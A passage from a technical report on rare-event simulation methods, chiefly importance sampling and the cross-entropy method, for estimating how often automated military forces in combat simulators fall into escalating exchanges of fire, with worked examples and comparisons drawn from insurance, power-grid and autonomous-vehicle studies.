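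The analyst can test for missing state by saving a run halfway, restarting it with the same random numbers the original used, and comparing the two. If any engagement differs, the saved state is incomplete. The analyst then restarts the run several times with new random numbers and checks that the copies diverge. If the program restores the saved random number generator in every copy, the copies will be identical and a hundred of them will contain no more information than one.

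Some simulators can't save their state. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search method that needs access only to the simulator's random number generator. It returns to an earlier point in a run by starting again and replaying the same random numbers. An analyst could use this for splitting by replaying a run up to the point of copying and then switching to new random numbers. Each copy has to repeat the earlier part of the run, so a copy made eight minutes into a ten-minute run must replay those eight minutes before anything new happens.

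### Repeating a run

A computer generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. If a run is repeatable, engineers can reproduce a spiral from the run's seed alone and study it as often as they like.

It helps to use one seed for the starting conditions and another for events during the run, so that the analyst can hold the starting position fixed and vary the rest. *Ensure repeatability*, a guide to Alchemist, a simulator of many interacting devices, describes this option. If a few starting positions produce nearly all the spirals, whether a spiral occurs depends mostly on the starting conditions, and importance sampling should concentrate on them.

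The guide also advises against running operations in parallel. If two parts of a program draw from the same generator at once, the order of the draws can depend on how busy the computer is. Separate runs can still go on separate computers, each with its own seed. Neural networks cause a related problem because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time and round them differently. Even a tiny difference can change a policy's decision from holding fire to firing.

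Some combat simulators are hard to adapt, and Abmarl's *AI-Enabled Conflict Simulation* describes the difficulties with one called JCATS. In interactive mode, a user can pause and query the simulation, but it runs artificially slowly so that people can keep up. Batch mode requires plans scripted in advance, which leaves little room for control programs that react to each other.

AFSIM, a simulation framework that the US Air Force Research Laboratory manages, is more open. According to DSIAC (2023), a US defence information centre, it is free to US government agencies and eligible defence companies, and approved users can get the full source code. They can write their own plug-ins in C++ and connect the simulator to Python, so they could add whatever an estimation method needs. However, each plug-in may keep its own data in memory, which the program would also have to save.

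### What each method needs

| Method | What the analyst needs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo | A simulator that runs from start to finish and a rule that detects spirals | The budget allows for about 100 spirals, or a loose upper limit is enough |
| Importance sampling | The ability to change the probabilities of the random draws, and to calculate the probability of each draw before and after the change | The analyst knows what makes spirals more likely, and a few random quantities matter most |
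| Cross-entropy method | The same, plus a family of distributions with adjustable settings | The analyst knows which quantities matter but not how far to change them |
| Multilevel splitting | Save and restart, fresh randomness after each copy, and a good score | The probabilities are hard to access or change, and spirals build up in many random steps |

Neither naive Monte Carlo nor splitting requires the analyst to calculate any probabilities, but both need the simulator to draw from the right distributions.

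A sensible first step is a trial of perhaps 10,000 ordinary runs. In the two-force example with m = 0.8, the trial would produce about 100 spirals, enough for a relative error of 10 percent. With m = 0.7, it would produce about 12, for a relative error of 29 percent, and reducing the error to 10 percent would take about 83,000 runs. Naive Monte Carlo is still the best choice in that case, unless each run is very slow. With m = 0.5, the trial would almost certainly produce no spirals, and the other methods become worthwhile.

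López and Azarbahram's results suggest a similar boundary. They gave naive Monte Carlo and splitting the same budget of 5 million time steps. This was enough for about 4,167 full runs, so the smallest nonzero estimate naive Monte Carlo could produce was 1 in 4,167. Splitting did better where the probability of failure was below about 1 in 1,000, though that boundary would change with the budget.

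Even a trial without spirals helps with the choice between splitting and importance sampling. With m = 0.5, about 8 of the 10,000 runs would reach 20 engagements. This shows that long chains build up through shorter ones, so chain length is a reasonable first score for splitting. If the longest chain in the trial had only 5 engagements, a spiral might depend on a rare condition that never occurred, such as a fault that switches both forces to a more aggressive mode. Splitting is a poor choice then, because nothing in an ordinary run shows that it is getting closer to the fault, but importance sampling can make the fault more common.

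Splitting suits long runs better than importance sampling, which has to correct for every draw it changes, and these corrections multiply. But the efficiency of splitting depends strongly on the levels at which the program copies runs, according to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026).

An analyst can use importance sampling even if a policy's inner workings are secret. If the policy is deterministic, the analyst only needs to control its input noise. If the policy makes random choices, the analyst can leave those alone and change only the input noise, but this works badly if spirals are rare because of those choices.

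### LANTERN

The most relevant published work with a military simulator is *AI-driven adaptive analysis for finding emergent behavior in military capability design* (2024), which appeared in the April 2026 issue of the Journal of Defense Modeling and Simulation. It presents LANTERN, a search method that uses Bayesian optimization to find rare, extreme outcomes in AFSIM. A statistical model, fitted to the results so far, predicts the outcome for untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is. The program uses these predictions to choose the next setting, runs the simulator with it and updates the model.

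In the first of two scenarios, aircraft try to reach a target through air defences. The search varied only the point at which the aircraft turn, to find turning points that gave them an unusually good chance of survival. A reference map made from 300,000 runs showed three narrow peaks. A widely used form of Bayesian optimization converged on only one of them. A new version, which divides the range into sections and avoids peaks it has already found, located 88 percent of the peaks on average over eight repeated searches, using 3 percent of the computation needed for the map.

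The 3 percent figure overstates how good the search is, because locating three peaks doesn't take 300,000 runs. Comparing it with random sampling is a better measure of the improvement. The new version was about four times as successful at finding all three peaks.

The second scenario was an air battle between two groups of four fighters. The search again varied one quantity, the distance at which the red side fired its medium-range missiles, as a fraction of their maximum range. This time it looked for distances at which chance sometimes made the missiles miss by an unusually wide margin. Over nine repeated searches, it found 140 percent more of these extremes than random sampling did with the same computing effort. In the plotted example, however, extremes occurred around two firing distances, and both the search and random sampling failed to find one of them.

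These demonstrations used a single variable, whereas a spiral may depend on dozens. The study also averaged the outcome over 10 or more runs at each setting. A search for spirals should record the longest chain at each setting instead, because one long chain among 80 short ones barely changes the average.

Like any optimiser, LANTERN picks samples that look promising, so its samples don't give a probability. The variables have no natural probabilities either, because a turning point and a firing distance are tactics that a commander chooses. The study gives no estimate of how often a commander would choose each one.

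Bayesian optimization can help estimate the probability of a spiral if the inputs have a distribution. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses it both to search for failures and to estimate their probability. The method suits problems with a handful of inputs better than a battle with thousands of random draws, because its statistical model needs enough samples to cover the range of every input.

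No one seems to have published a rare-event estimate from a combat simulation in 2025 or 2026. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) proposes using search software from tests of automatic car brakes to look for conditions, such as jamming, that make a drone's navigation or target identification fail, but it gives no probability estimate. The nearest precedent may be *Estimation of cyber network risk using rare event simulation* (Krall, Kuhl and Yang, 2020), which estimates the risk of rare intrusions into computer networks. It appeared in the same journal as LANTERN, so the approach is not new to defence modellers.

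### The most likely spiral

Lee and colleagues' method, adaptive stress testing, extends ordinary search by looking for the most likely path to a failure. It rewards a program both for finding failures and for reaching them through probable events. They used it on prototypes of an aircraft collision avoidance system to find the most likely ways for two or three aircraft to nearly collide. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the same method for ships.

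The result includes the probability of a path, which is easy to mistake for the probability of failure. In the two-force example with m = 0.5, the most likely path to 50 engagements is a strict one-for-one exchange, in which each of the first 49 engagements provokes exactly one response. The probability of one response is 0.5 × e^(−0.5), or about 0.303, so the probability of the whole path is

0.303^49 ≈ 4 × 10⁻²⁶

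The probability of a spiral in the model is 7.3 × 10⁻⁷. This is nearly 20 orders of magnitude larger than the probability of reaching 50 engagements through a strict one-for-one exchange, because an enormous number of other paths also lead to 50 engagements.

### From a search to an estimate

A search can supply a list of routes to a spiral. An estimator needs this list because it can easily miss a route that the analyst didn't think of. Corso and colleagues state that in importance sampling, the altered probabilities must give every run that ends in failure some chance of occurring. In practice a tiny chance isn't enough, since a route that never comes up in the sample adds nothing to the estimate.

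The earlier example of rare unstable encounters shows how much a search can save. In that example, m was 0.5 for nearly all triggers but 1.2 for one in 100,000. Suppose a search finds that spirals are common when a particular type of jamming confuses both forces, and that this jamming, C, accounts for the unstable encounters. The analyst can then divide the probability into two parts:

p = P(C) × P(spiral | C) + P(not C) × P(spiral | not C)

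The first part is 1 in 100,000 times 0.32, or 3.2 in a million. Because spirals are common under jamming, a little over 200 ordinary runs with the jamming switched on are enough to estimate the 0.32 with a relative error of 10 percent. The second part is about 0.7 in a million. Estimating it still requires a method for rare events, but the estimate doesn't have to be very accurate, because a 50 percent error in it would change the total by less than 10 percent.

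Reducing the computation this way requires knowing how often the jamming occurs. If the true frequency is one in 10,000 triggers instead of the assumed one in 100,000, the probability of a spiral is about 33 in a million instead of 4, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake.

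## Importance sampling: making both forces readier to respond

To see more spirals, an analyst can make both simulated forces readier to respond than they really are. In the two-force example, raising the response ratio from 0.5 to 0.98 increases the share of runs that spiral from one in 1.4 million to about one in ten. That share is far too high, but because the analyst chose the change, the program can calculate how much more likely the change made each run and correct for that exactly.

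In importance sampling, the program draws its runs from an altered set of probabilities called the proposal distribution. A run's weight is its probability under the true model divided by its probability under the proposal distribution. If a particular spiral is 1,000 times as likely under the proposal distribution as under the true model, its weight is 0.001, and it counts as a thousandth of a spiral.

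### Why the estimate is unbiased

As before, let x be the list of all random inputs to a run and D the set of inputs that lead to a spiral. Let P(x) be the probability of x under the true model and Q(x) its probability under the proposal. The weight is w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), and the probability of a spiral is

p = Σ P(x) = Σ w(x) Q(x), with both sums over all x in D

The second sum is an average over runs drawn from the proposal, in which each spiral counts as its weight and every other run counts as zero. The estimate from n runs is therefore

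p̂ = (sum of the weights of the spirals) / n

where n includes the runs without a spiral. The estimate is unbiased for any proposal that gives every possible spiral some chance of occurring. (For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums.)

The choice of proposal affects only the accuracy. If M is the average squared weight, again counting zero for runs without a spiral, then

relative error = √((M/p² − 1) / n)

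In naive Monte Carlo every weight is 1, so M equals p and the formula reduces to the one for naive Monte Carlo.

The ideal proposal is the true model restricted to spirals: Q(x) = P(x)/p for x in D, and zero elsewhere. Every run would be a spiral with a weight of exactly p, so one run would give the exact answer. Beck and Zuev point out that this proposal is purely theoretical, because writing it down requires knowing p. But it shows that a good proposal should produce different spirals in roughly the same relative proportions as the true model.

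### The two-force example

The usual way to alter a distribution is exponential tilting, which multiplies the probability of each value k by e^(θk), for some chosen θ, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Tilting a Poisson distribution with mean m gives another Poisson distribution, with mean m′ = m e^θ. For example, a θ of 0.673 raises the mean from 0.5 to 0.98. The cross-entropy method, described in the next section, can find this new mean.

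If an engagement provokes k responses, the true probability of that draw divided by the tilted one is e^(m′−m) (m/m′)^k. A chain of s engagements contains s draws and s − 1 responses in total, so multiplying the ratios gives the weight of the whole chain:

w = e^(s(m′−m)) (m/m′)^(s−1)

The weight depends only on the length of the chain. A spiral of exactly 50 engagements has a weight of about 1.3 in 10,000, and one of 60 has a weight of 1.8 in 100,000. The weight of a 100-engagement spiral is close to zero, which is correct because few spirals in the true model get that far.

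Adding up the squared weights over all lengths gives an M of about 102p². A relative error of 10 percent therefore takes about 10,000 runs, whereas naive Monte Carlo needs 137 million, almost 14,000 times as many. About 960 of the 10,000 runs would be spirals.

The saving in computing time is smaller because tilted runs are longer. The average chain has 50 engagements at m′ = 0.98, compared with 2 at m = 0.5, so the number of engagements to simulate falls only about 550-fold.

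| Method | Runs for 10 percent relative error | Average engagements per run | Total engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo | 137 million | 2 | 275 million |
| Tilted, each chain run to its end | 10,000 | 50 | 500,000 |
| Tilted, stopping at 50 engagements | 10,000 at most | 10 | 100,000 at most |

The last row shows an easy improvement, which is to stop simulating a chain once it reaches 50 engagements, because it is then a spiral whatever happens next. The weight then includes only the draws made so far. If the program has drawn responses for j engagements and found k responses in total, the weight is e^(j(m′−m)) (m/m′)^k. This equals the average weight over all the ways the chain could have continued, and replacing a random quantity with its average can't increase the variance.

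Making spirals as common as possible is a mistake. At m′ = 2, about 80 percent of runs reach 50 engagements, but most do so through explosive growth that the true model almost never produces. A typical spiral has a weight millions of times smaller than p, and nearly all of the true probability comes from slower chains that the proposal rarely generates.

If both policies are deterministic, the analyst changes the sensor errors and message delays instead of the number of responses. Suppose a radar gives a false alarm in 1 percent of scans and the proposal raises this to 5 percent. Each false alarm multiplies the weight by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, and each quiet scan multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Leaving out the quiet scans would cause a large error, because 100 of them multiply the weight by 62.

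### Forces that provoke each other over time

Karim and colleagues tilt a Hawkes process, the branching model with timing, in which insurance claims arrive in two mutually exciting streams. Premiums normally exceed claims, so the insurer's net losses tend to fall over time. The insurer is ruined if its net losses ever exceed the initial reserve.

Since the cluster sizes have no known formula, Karim and colleagues use a fixed-point equation. A cluster consists of one event and the clusters that its direct offspring start, so the generating function of the cluster size appears on both sides of the equation. Solving it numerically gives the value of θ at which the tilted losses tend to rise instead of fall. They then show that the tilted process is also mutually exciting, with different settings. Its background rates and decay functions are larger by constant factors, and the distributions of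 claim sizes and of the random strength of each event's effect are tilted too.

With a larger decay function, each engagement between two automated forces would provoke more responses, with the same typical delays. In the insurance problem, ruin is certain under the tilted process, so every run contributes to the estimate.

Karim and colleagues prove that this estimator is asymptotically efficient. As the reserve grows, the probability of ruin shrinks exponentially, and the standard deviation of the weights shrinks at least as fast on a logarithmic scale. The number of runs needed for a given relative error therefore grows more slowly than any exponential, whereas for naive Monte Carlo it grows exponentially. Because the proof establishes only this trend, their measurements are needed to show how many runs a particular reserve requires.

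The table gives their results for a relative error of 5 percent. The last column is the time naive Monte Carlo took divided by the time importance sampling took.

| Initial reserve | Probability of ruin | Naive runs | Tilted runs | Speed-up in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.4 percent | 4,368 | 232 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 2.7 percent | 14,012 | 267 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 0.4 percent | 96,074 | 355 | 11 |
| 60 | 0.065 percent | 747,083 | 401 | 143 |

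At a reserve of 10, importance sampling was slower than naive Monte Carlo, even though it needed far fewer runs. At 60, it needed about 1,860 times fewer runs but was only 143 times as fast, because each tilted run took about 13 times as long. Karim and colleagues also list larger speed-ups, up to 9 quadrillion times at a reserve of 300, but they extrapolated these because naive Monte Carlo would have taken too long. They did measure the number of tilted runs needed at that reserve, which was 683 for a probability of about 1 in 800 billion.

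### Cascading power failures

A power cut can spread much like an exchange of fire. When one line fails, it overloads others, which may then fail too. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems*, simulated these cascades in stages. At each one, the program uses the current state of the grid to calculate every component's probability of failing, draws at random which ones fail, and updates the grid. The run ends when nothing new fails.

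Their importance sampling multiplies each component's failure probability by a fixed factor, up to a cap. The program does this at each stage and multiplies the weight by the ratio of true to altered probability, so nobody has to write down the probability of a whole cascade in advance. This method, called sequential importance sampling, would suit an engagement simulator that moves forward in small time steps.

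On a standard test grid of 300 buses (the junctions where lines meet), 2,000 of these altered runs gave nearly the same results as 50,000 naive runs for blackouts of up to 1,000 megawatts. Above that size, where the probability falls below 1 in 10,000, the naive runs produced no blackouts. The altered runs produced some as large as 1,400 megawatts, with an estimated probability of nearly 1 in 100 million.

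Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 let the runs reach blackouts of over 2,000 megawatts, but made the estimates for blackouts below 600 megawatts less accurate than those from naive Monte Carlo. Similarly, on a real Chinese provincial grid with 1,122 buses, the variance of the estimated probability was about 40 percent higher than with naive Monte Carlo for blackouts above 1,000 megawatts, but 20 times lower for those above 3,000. A proposal that suits large spirals may therefore be a poor choice for small ones, and an analyst interested in several limits may need several proposals.

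The most extreme results are less trustworthy. Guo and colleagues estimated the probability of the largest blackouts on the test grid at nearly 10⁻¹⁶, from samples of 2,000 runs. With a factor of 2, each failure roughly halves a run's weight, so a single run with 42 failures would alone produce an estimate of that size. An estimate based on one or two runs could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and no naive simulation could check it.

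### Large numbers of interacting agents

An analyst cannot tilt each drone by hand in a swarm of several hundred. Mathematicians simplify such systems by assuming that the agents are interchangeable and each responds only to the average of all the others. As the number of agents grows, this average becomes predictable. A single agent then follows a McKean–Vlasov equation, a random equation of motion that depends on the probability distribution of its own solution. *Importance sampling for McKean-Vlasov SDEs* (2018) used large deviations theory, which identifies the most likely way for a rare event to happen, to choose a proposal for these equations.

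Ben Rached, Haji-Ali and colleagues (2022), in *Double-Loop Importance Sampling for McKean–Vlasov Stochastic Differential Equation*, simulate the crowd without any changes, record its average behaviour, and then tilt one extra agent moving through that recorded crowd. They tested this on the Kuramoto model, in which oscillators influence one another's rhythm. The rare event was that one oscillator's state passed a threshold, with a probability of about 1 in 4,000. Importance sampling reduced the variance about 1,000-fold. For a relative error tolerance of 5 percent, it needed about 10,600 simulated paths of the extra oscillator, against an estimated 25 million without it. In *Multilevel Importance Sampling for Rare Events Associated With the McKean–Vlasov Equation* (2022), the same team combined many cheap, coarse simulations with a few detailed ones. Halving the error tolerance then multiplies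 the cost by about 8 instead of 16. (Despite the name, this has nothing to do with multilevel splitting.)

The method is suited to studying whether one drone will behave strangely in an otherwise normal swarm, but not to studying a spiral. In a spiral, agents react to each other, and here the recorded agents can't react to the tilted one.

*Importance Sampling for the Empirical Measure of Weakly Interacting Diffusions* (Bezemek and Heldman, 2022) deals with rare behaviour of a whole population of agents. Its method pushes every agent by an amount that depends on the positions of all the others. In the paper's simplest example, the number of naive runs needed for a given relative error grows exponentially with the number of agents. With 20 agents and one unit of noise each, naive simulation needs 485 million runs to reach even a relative error of 100 percent, while the paper's estimator has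 no error. In other systems, under suitable conditions, the method's relative error shrinks as the number of agents grows.

This is closer to what estimating a spiral's probability requires, but Bezemek and Heldman estimate the average of a smooth function of the crowd's final state and leave the probabilities of events, including first passages, to later work. The units in a real force are also not interchangeable. A radar ship and a cheap drone respond differently, and a unit usually reacts to the particular shot fired at it.

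### When the weights degenerate

A run's weight is the product of one factor per draw, so slight changes to many draws can make the weights very uneven. Suppose a run uses 1,000 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the proposal shifts the mean of each by 0.1, too little to notice in a single draw. The weights average 1 but have a variance of e^10 − 1, or about 22,000. Half of all runs have a weight below 0.007. Fewer than one run in 1,000 has a weight above 148, but those runs account for half of the average.

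Most small samples contain none of the heavy runs, so their estimates are too low. In a demonstration consistent with this, Beck and Zuev used 10,000 runs to estimate the probability that a system under random pushes leaves a safe region. Importance sampling was accurate with 10 random inputs, but strongly underestimated the probability as the number approached 100. In the extreme case, described in *Importance Sampling* (2015), a single run ends up with nearly all of the total weight unless the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of draws.

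The number of runs needed depends on how far the proposal distribution is from the target distribution, which for a rare event is the true model restricted to that event. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that, under fairly general conditions, this number is about e^K. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under the target of the logarithm of the ratio of target probability to proposal probability. With 1,000 shifted draws and the whole unshifted model as the target, K is 5 and e^K is about 148.

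That is far below the 22,000 that the variance suggests. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that a few very large weights dominate the variance, whereas averaging logarithms reduces their effect. Estimates start to be useful at the smaller number of runs, but good accuracy takes many more. In the two-force example with m′ = 0.98, e^K is about 80, and a relative error of 10 percent takes 10,000 runs.

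A single run of an engagement simulation can easily use far more than 1,000 draws. If ten radars each draw one sensor error per second for ten minutes, a run contains 6,000 draws. Shifting them all by 0.1 gives a K of 30, which requires about e^30, or 10 trillion, runs.

Large numbers of draws don't always cause this problem. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) argues that it arises only because the target and the proposal tend to become less alike as the number of draws increases. Suppose a spiral occurs whenever the 1,000 draws add up to more than 100, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,300. Shifting every draw by 0.1 then works very well, because the true model's draws are distributed roughly that way when their total exceeds 100. About 360 runs give a relative error of 10 percent, whereas naive simulation needs nearly 130,000.

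But if a spiral depends on only ten of the draws, shifting the other 990 does not make it more likely and multiplies the average squared weight by about 20,000. The analyst should alter only the draws that the spiral depends on. The others then have the same probability under both distributions, so they cancel out of the weight. For inputs with normal distributions, *Optimal projection to improve parametric importance sampling in high dimension* (2021) shows which few combinations of inputs are most worth altering.

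### The missed route

Degenerate weights produce visible signs, such as estimates that vary widely when the analyst repeats them. A proposal that omits one of the routes to a spiral is harder to notice, because its estimates can be wrong but still consistent from one repetition to the next.

We can add an invented fault to the two-force example. A flaw in a sensor that both forces use has a 3 in a million chance per trigger of making them both fire continuously, which turns the run into a spiral without any further random draws. The true probability of a spiral is now about 3.7 in a million, of which 0.7 in a million comes from ordinary chains of responses. An analyst who doesn't know about the fault tilts only the responses, as before, and makes 10,000 runs.

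The chance that the fault occurs in at least one run is 3 percent. The other 97 percent of the time, the estimate is about 0.7 in a million, a fifth of the true value, with a reported relative error of 10 percent. When the fault does occur, it usually appears in only one run. The proposal didn't change the fault's probability, so that run has a weight of 1, and the estimate jumps to about 100 in a million, 27 times too high. The average over many repetitions is correct, but an analyst who makes the estimate once will almost certainly report an underestimate with a small relative error.

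Beck and Zuev produced the same failure on purpose. Pushes in either of two opposite directions could drive their system out of the safe region, with a total probability of 0.0034. A proposal that covered both directions gave the right answer, and its estimates varied by 8.3 percent between repetitions. A proposal that covered only one direction gave 0.0018, but it looked more precise because its estimates varied by only 5.5 percent.

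A similar problem arises when the event is that either of two totals passes its limit. Karim and colleagues note that a proposal tilted towards the total more likely to pass can still produce runs in which only the other one does, and the weights of those runs have no upper bound. They suggest estimating the probability that each total passes, using a separate tilt for each, and the probability that both pass, then combining the three estimates.

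### Effective sample size and defensive mixtures

The usual check on the weights is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For a rare event, the sums in the effective sample size include only the runs that spiral. The effective sample size equals the number of spirals if all their weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. In the two-force example, the 960 or so spirals among 10,000 tilted runs have an effective sample size of about 98. This is consistent with the estimate's relative error of about 10 percent, since naive Monte Carlo needs about 100 spirals to reach the same error.

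The effective sample size can't reveal the missed route, because it uses only the spirals in the sample. With the sensor fault in the model, the effective sample size is about 98 in the 97 percent of cases where the fault doesn't appear, and about 1 when it does. An analyst who discards that one run as an outlier loses the only evidence of where most of the risk lies.

A defensive mixture protects against very large weights. Before each run, the program chooses at random whether to use the true model, with probability α, or the tilted proposal. The weight of the run becomes

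w = P(x) / (αP(x) + (1 − α)Q(x))

which can never exceed 1/α. With α at 0.1, no weight is above 10. This helps if the tilt makes some spirals rarer than they really are. For example, a proposal that shortens every message delay might almost never produce a slow spiral, and the few it did produce could have weights in the thousands. The price is modest, since the analyst needs only about 11 percent more runs to keep the same number of tilted ones.

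Mixing the true model with the tilted one would not have found the sensor fault, because the fault is equally rare in both. The mixture needs a component in which the fault is common. Suppose the program forces the fault in 10 percent of runs and tilts the responses in the rest. The runs with a fault then have weights of about 3 in 100,000, and the same 10,000 runs estimate the full probability of 3.7 in a million with a relative error of about 3 percent. But the analyst can include such a component only after learning that the fault exists.

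## Cross-entropy method: learning where to sample

In the two-force example, only one number needs tilting, and an analyst could find a good value by trial and error. A detailed simulation may have hundreds of adjustable probabilities, and nobody knows in advance which ones lead to spirals or how far to change them. The cross-entropy method learns this from simulation runs. It first runs the true model, picks out the runs that came closest to a spiral, and shifts the probabilities towards what happened in them. It then repeats the process with the new probabilities until spirals are common.

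### The algorithm

The analyst first chooses a family of proposal distributions, Q_v, where v stands for the adjustable settings, such as the false alarm rate of each radar. The best member of the family is the one closest to the ideal proposal Q*, the true model restricted to spirals. The method measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section, with Q* as the target:

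D(Q*, Q_v) = Σ Q*(x) ln(Q*(x) / Q_v(x))

For a spiral, Q*(x) is P(x)/p, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising

Σ P(x) ln Q_v(x), with the sum over all x in D

The unknown p has dropped out, because dividing the whole sum by p doesn't change which v makes it largest.

An analyst could instead look for the v that minimizes the variance of the estimate. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, explain that this is generally hard, whereas the sum above has a simple explicit solution for many common distributions. In the two-force example, the cross-entropy method gives a response ratio of 0.982, while the variance is smallest at about 0.981, so using the simpler method adds almost no variance.

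The algorithm has six steps:

1. Draw N runs from the current proposal, which in the first round is the true model.
2. Give each run a score for how close it came to a spiral, and rank the runs.
3. Set a threshold at the score that the top fraction ρ of the runs reach. If this is beyond the limit that defines a spiral, lower it to that limit.
4. Take the runs at or above the threshold, known as the elite runs, and choose the v that maximises Σ w(x) ln Q_v(x) over them, where w(x) is the weight of each run.
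5. If the threshold is still short of the limit, return to step 1 with the new v.
6. Otherwise, draw a larger set of fresh runs from the final proposal and compute the usual importance sampling estimate.

Step 4 uses weighted maximum likelihood to find the settings that make the elite runs most probable, counting each run by its weight. Kroese and his co-authors recommend a ρ between 0.01 and 0.1, and suggest that 1,000 runs per round may be enough for learning when the final estimate uses 100,000. The final estimate needs new runs because the program has fitted the proposal to chance features of the learning runs.

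### Three rounds of the two-force example

The score here is the length of the chain. In a chain of s engagements, the program makes s draws and finds s − 1 responses, so ln Q_v equals (s − 1) ln m′ − sm′ plus terms that don't involve m′. Setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives

m′ = Σ w(s − 1) / Σ ws

This is the weighted number of responses divided by the weighted number of engagements, which equals 1 − 1/L, where L is the weighted average length of the elite chains. The table shows what to expect with 1,000 runs per round and a ρ of 5 percent.

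| Round | Response ratio used | Threshold | Elite runs | Weighted average length | New response ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 54 | 8.5 | 0.883 |
| 2 | 0.883 | 37 | 50 | 40.9 | 0.976 |
| 3 | 0.976 | 50 | 93 | 54.1 | 0.982 |

No run in the first round comes near 50 engagements, but the longest chains are enough to show which way to move the ratio. By the third round, the top 5 percent of chains have at least about 127 engagements, so the program lowers the threshold to 50. Chains that reach 50 in the true model average about 54 engagements, which gives a ratio of 1 − 1/54, or about 0.98. The final estimate uses 10,000 fresh runs, bringing the total to 13,000, only 3,000 more than if the analyst had known the right ratio from the start.

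The weights stop the method from overshooting. The elite chains in the second round have an unweighted average length of about 85, because the tilted model produces many very long chains that the true model almost never would. Without weights, each round would push the response ratio closer to 1, and the method would end up searching for the longest possible chain.

A ρ of 10 percent would be a poor choice here. Even at a response ratio of 0.982, slightly less than 10 percent of runs reach 50 engagements, so the threshold would stall at around 47 until it rose by chance. Kroese and his co-authors note that an idealised version of the algorithm, without sampling error, is guaranteed to finish only if ρ is small enough.

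The program also has to follow each learning run to its natural end to get these numbers. If it instead stops every chain at 50 engagements, it has drawn responses for at most 49 of them and found at least 49 responses, so the new ratio is at least 1. The resulting proposal is also valid, provided the final runs stop at 50 engagements too.

### Finding out which draws matter

The method is more useful when there are several quantities to tilt. Kroese and colleagues apply it to a project with ten activities that each take one unit of time on average. Some activities can't start until others finish, and the rare event is that the project takes at least 20 units. With 100,000 runs per round, the threshold rose from 7 to 11, 15, 18 and 20. The final million runs gave a probability of 1.72 in a million with a relative error of 2 percent. A million naive runs gave 3 in a million with a relative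 error of 60 percent.

By the last round, the method had raised the average duration of three activities to about 4, but left one at 1.2. That activity lies only on a short path through the project, so delaying it rarely delays the whole project. This information was not an input to the program. In an engagement simulation, the same procedure could show that spirals depend on the message delays of two ships and hardly at all on the sensor errors of the other thirty.

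### Aircraft and road traffic

Aircraft collision avoidance resembles the two-force problem, because each aircraft's manoeuvre changes what the other one detects. Lincoln Laboratory (2008) fitted a statistical model of encounters to radar data, including how climb and turn rates vary during an encounter, so that simulations could draw random encounters from it and estimate the collision risk. The survey of safety validation by Corso and colleagues cites Kim and Kochenderfer (2016) for using the cross-entropy method to estimate how often collision avoidance systems fail. Kim and Kochenderfer tilted a small set of fixed parameters instead of every random step, according to Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*. This keeps the weights manageable, because each parameter contributes one factor to a run's weight however long the encounter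 lasts.

A larger test simulated six vehicles on a two-kilometre stretch of motorway in California. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, treated one car's driving software as a black box and shifted the distributions from which they sampled the other five vehicles' behaviour. These distributions covered the starting positions, angles and speeds, and 404 parameters of the neural network that imitated human drivers. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The method learned to box the tested car in and to make the vehicles behind it 20 percent faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as naive Monte Carlo.

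That is a small gain next to the two-force example, and the runs needed for learning can cancel it. For the strictest threshold in the first experiment, 100,000 tilted runs and 100,000 naive runs both gave an estimate of 20 in a million, with standard errors of 9 and 14. But learning the proposal took another 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. If the analyst had spent all 600,000 runs on naive Monte Carlo, the standard error would have been about 4.5. In the second experiment, the tested car used camera images and each run took about 15 times as long. There the team used only 20,000 runs for learning, and the method was worthwhile, reducing the standard error from 46 in a million to 18.

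The cross-entropy estimates also look slightly too low. O'Kelly and colleagues compare the two methods at eight thresholds, four in each experiment, and the cross-entropy estimate is below the naive one at seven of them. This is weaker evidence than seven independent comparisons would be, because within each experiment a run that passes a strict threshold also passes the looser ones. Low estimates would be expected if the proposal seldom produced some kinds of accident.

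Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the cross-entropy method gives little insight into the behaviour behind a near-crash. They studied one car cutting in front of another and searched over eight types of driver, such as one who cuts in fast and close. They report a 33 percent speed-up over cross-entropy, but on average near-crashes made up 4.1 percent of the runs with cross-entropy and only 3.4 percent with their method. Their weights varied less, which may mean that the estimate is more accurate or that the proposal covers fewer kinds of near-crash.

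### Tilting one side or both

O'Kelly's team could easily separate the car under test from the traffic around it, but with two automated forces, the analyst has to decide whether to change the sampling distribution for one force or both.

In the two-force example, tilting only one side works badly. If the two sides' draws are independent, the cross-entropy objective splits into a separate term for each side, so the refit for force 2 gives about 0.98 whether or not the program also tilts force 1. With force 1 left at 0.5, only one or two runs in 1,000 become spirals, compared with about 100 in 1,000 when both sides are at 0.98. A relative error of 10 percent then takes several million runs instead of 10,000. Tilting force 2 harder to compensate makes the estimate worse. At a ratio of 1.92 for force 2, chains are almost as self-sustaining as when both sides are at 0.98, but force 2 fires about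 twice as often as force 1. In real spirals the two sides fire about equally often, so the weights become extremely uneven and the estimate is less accurate than naive Monte Carlo.

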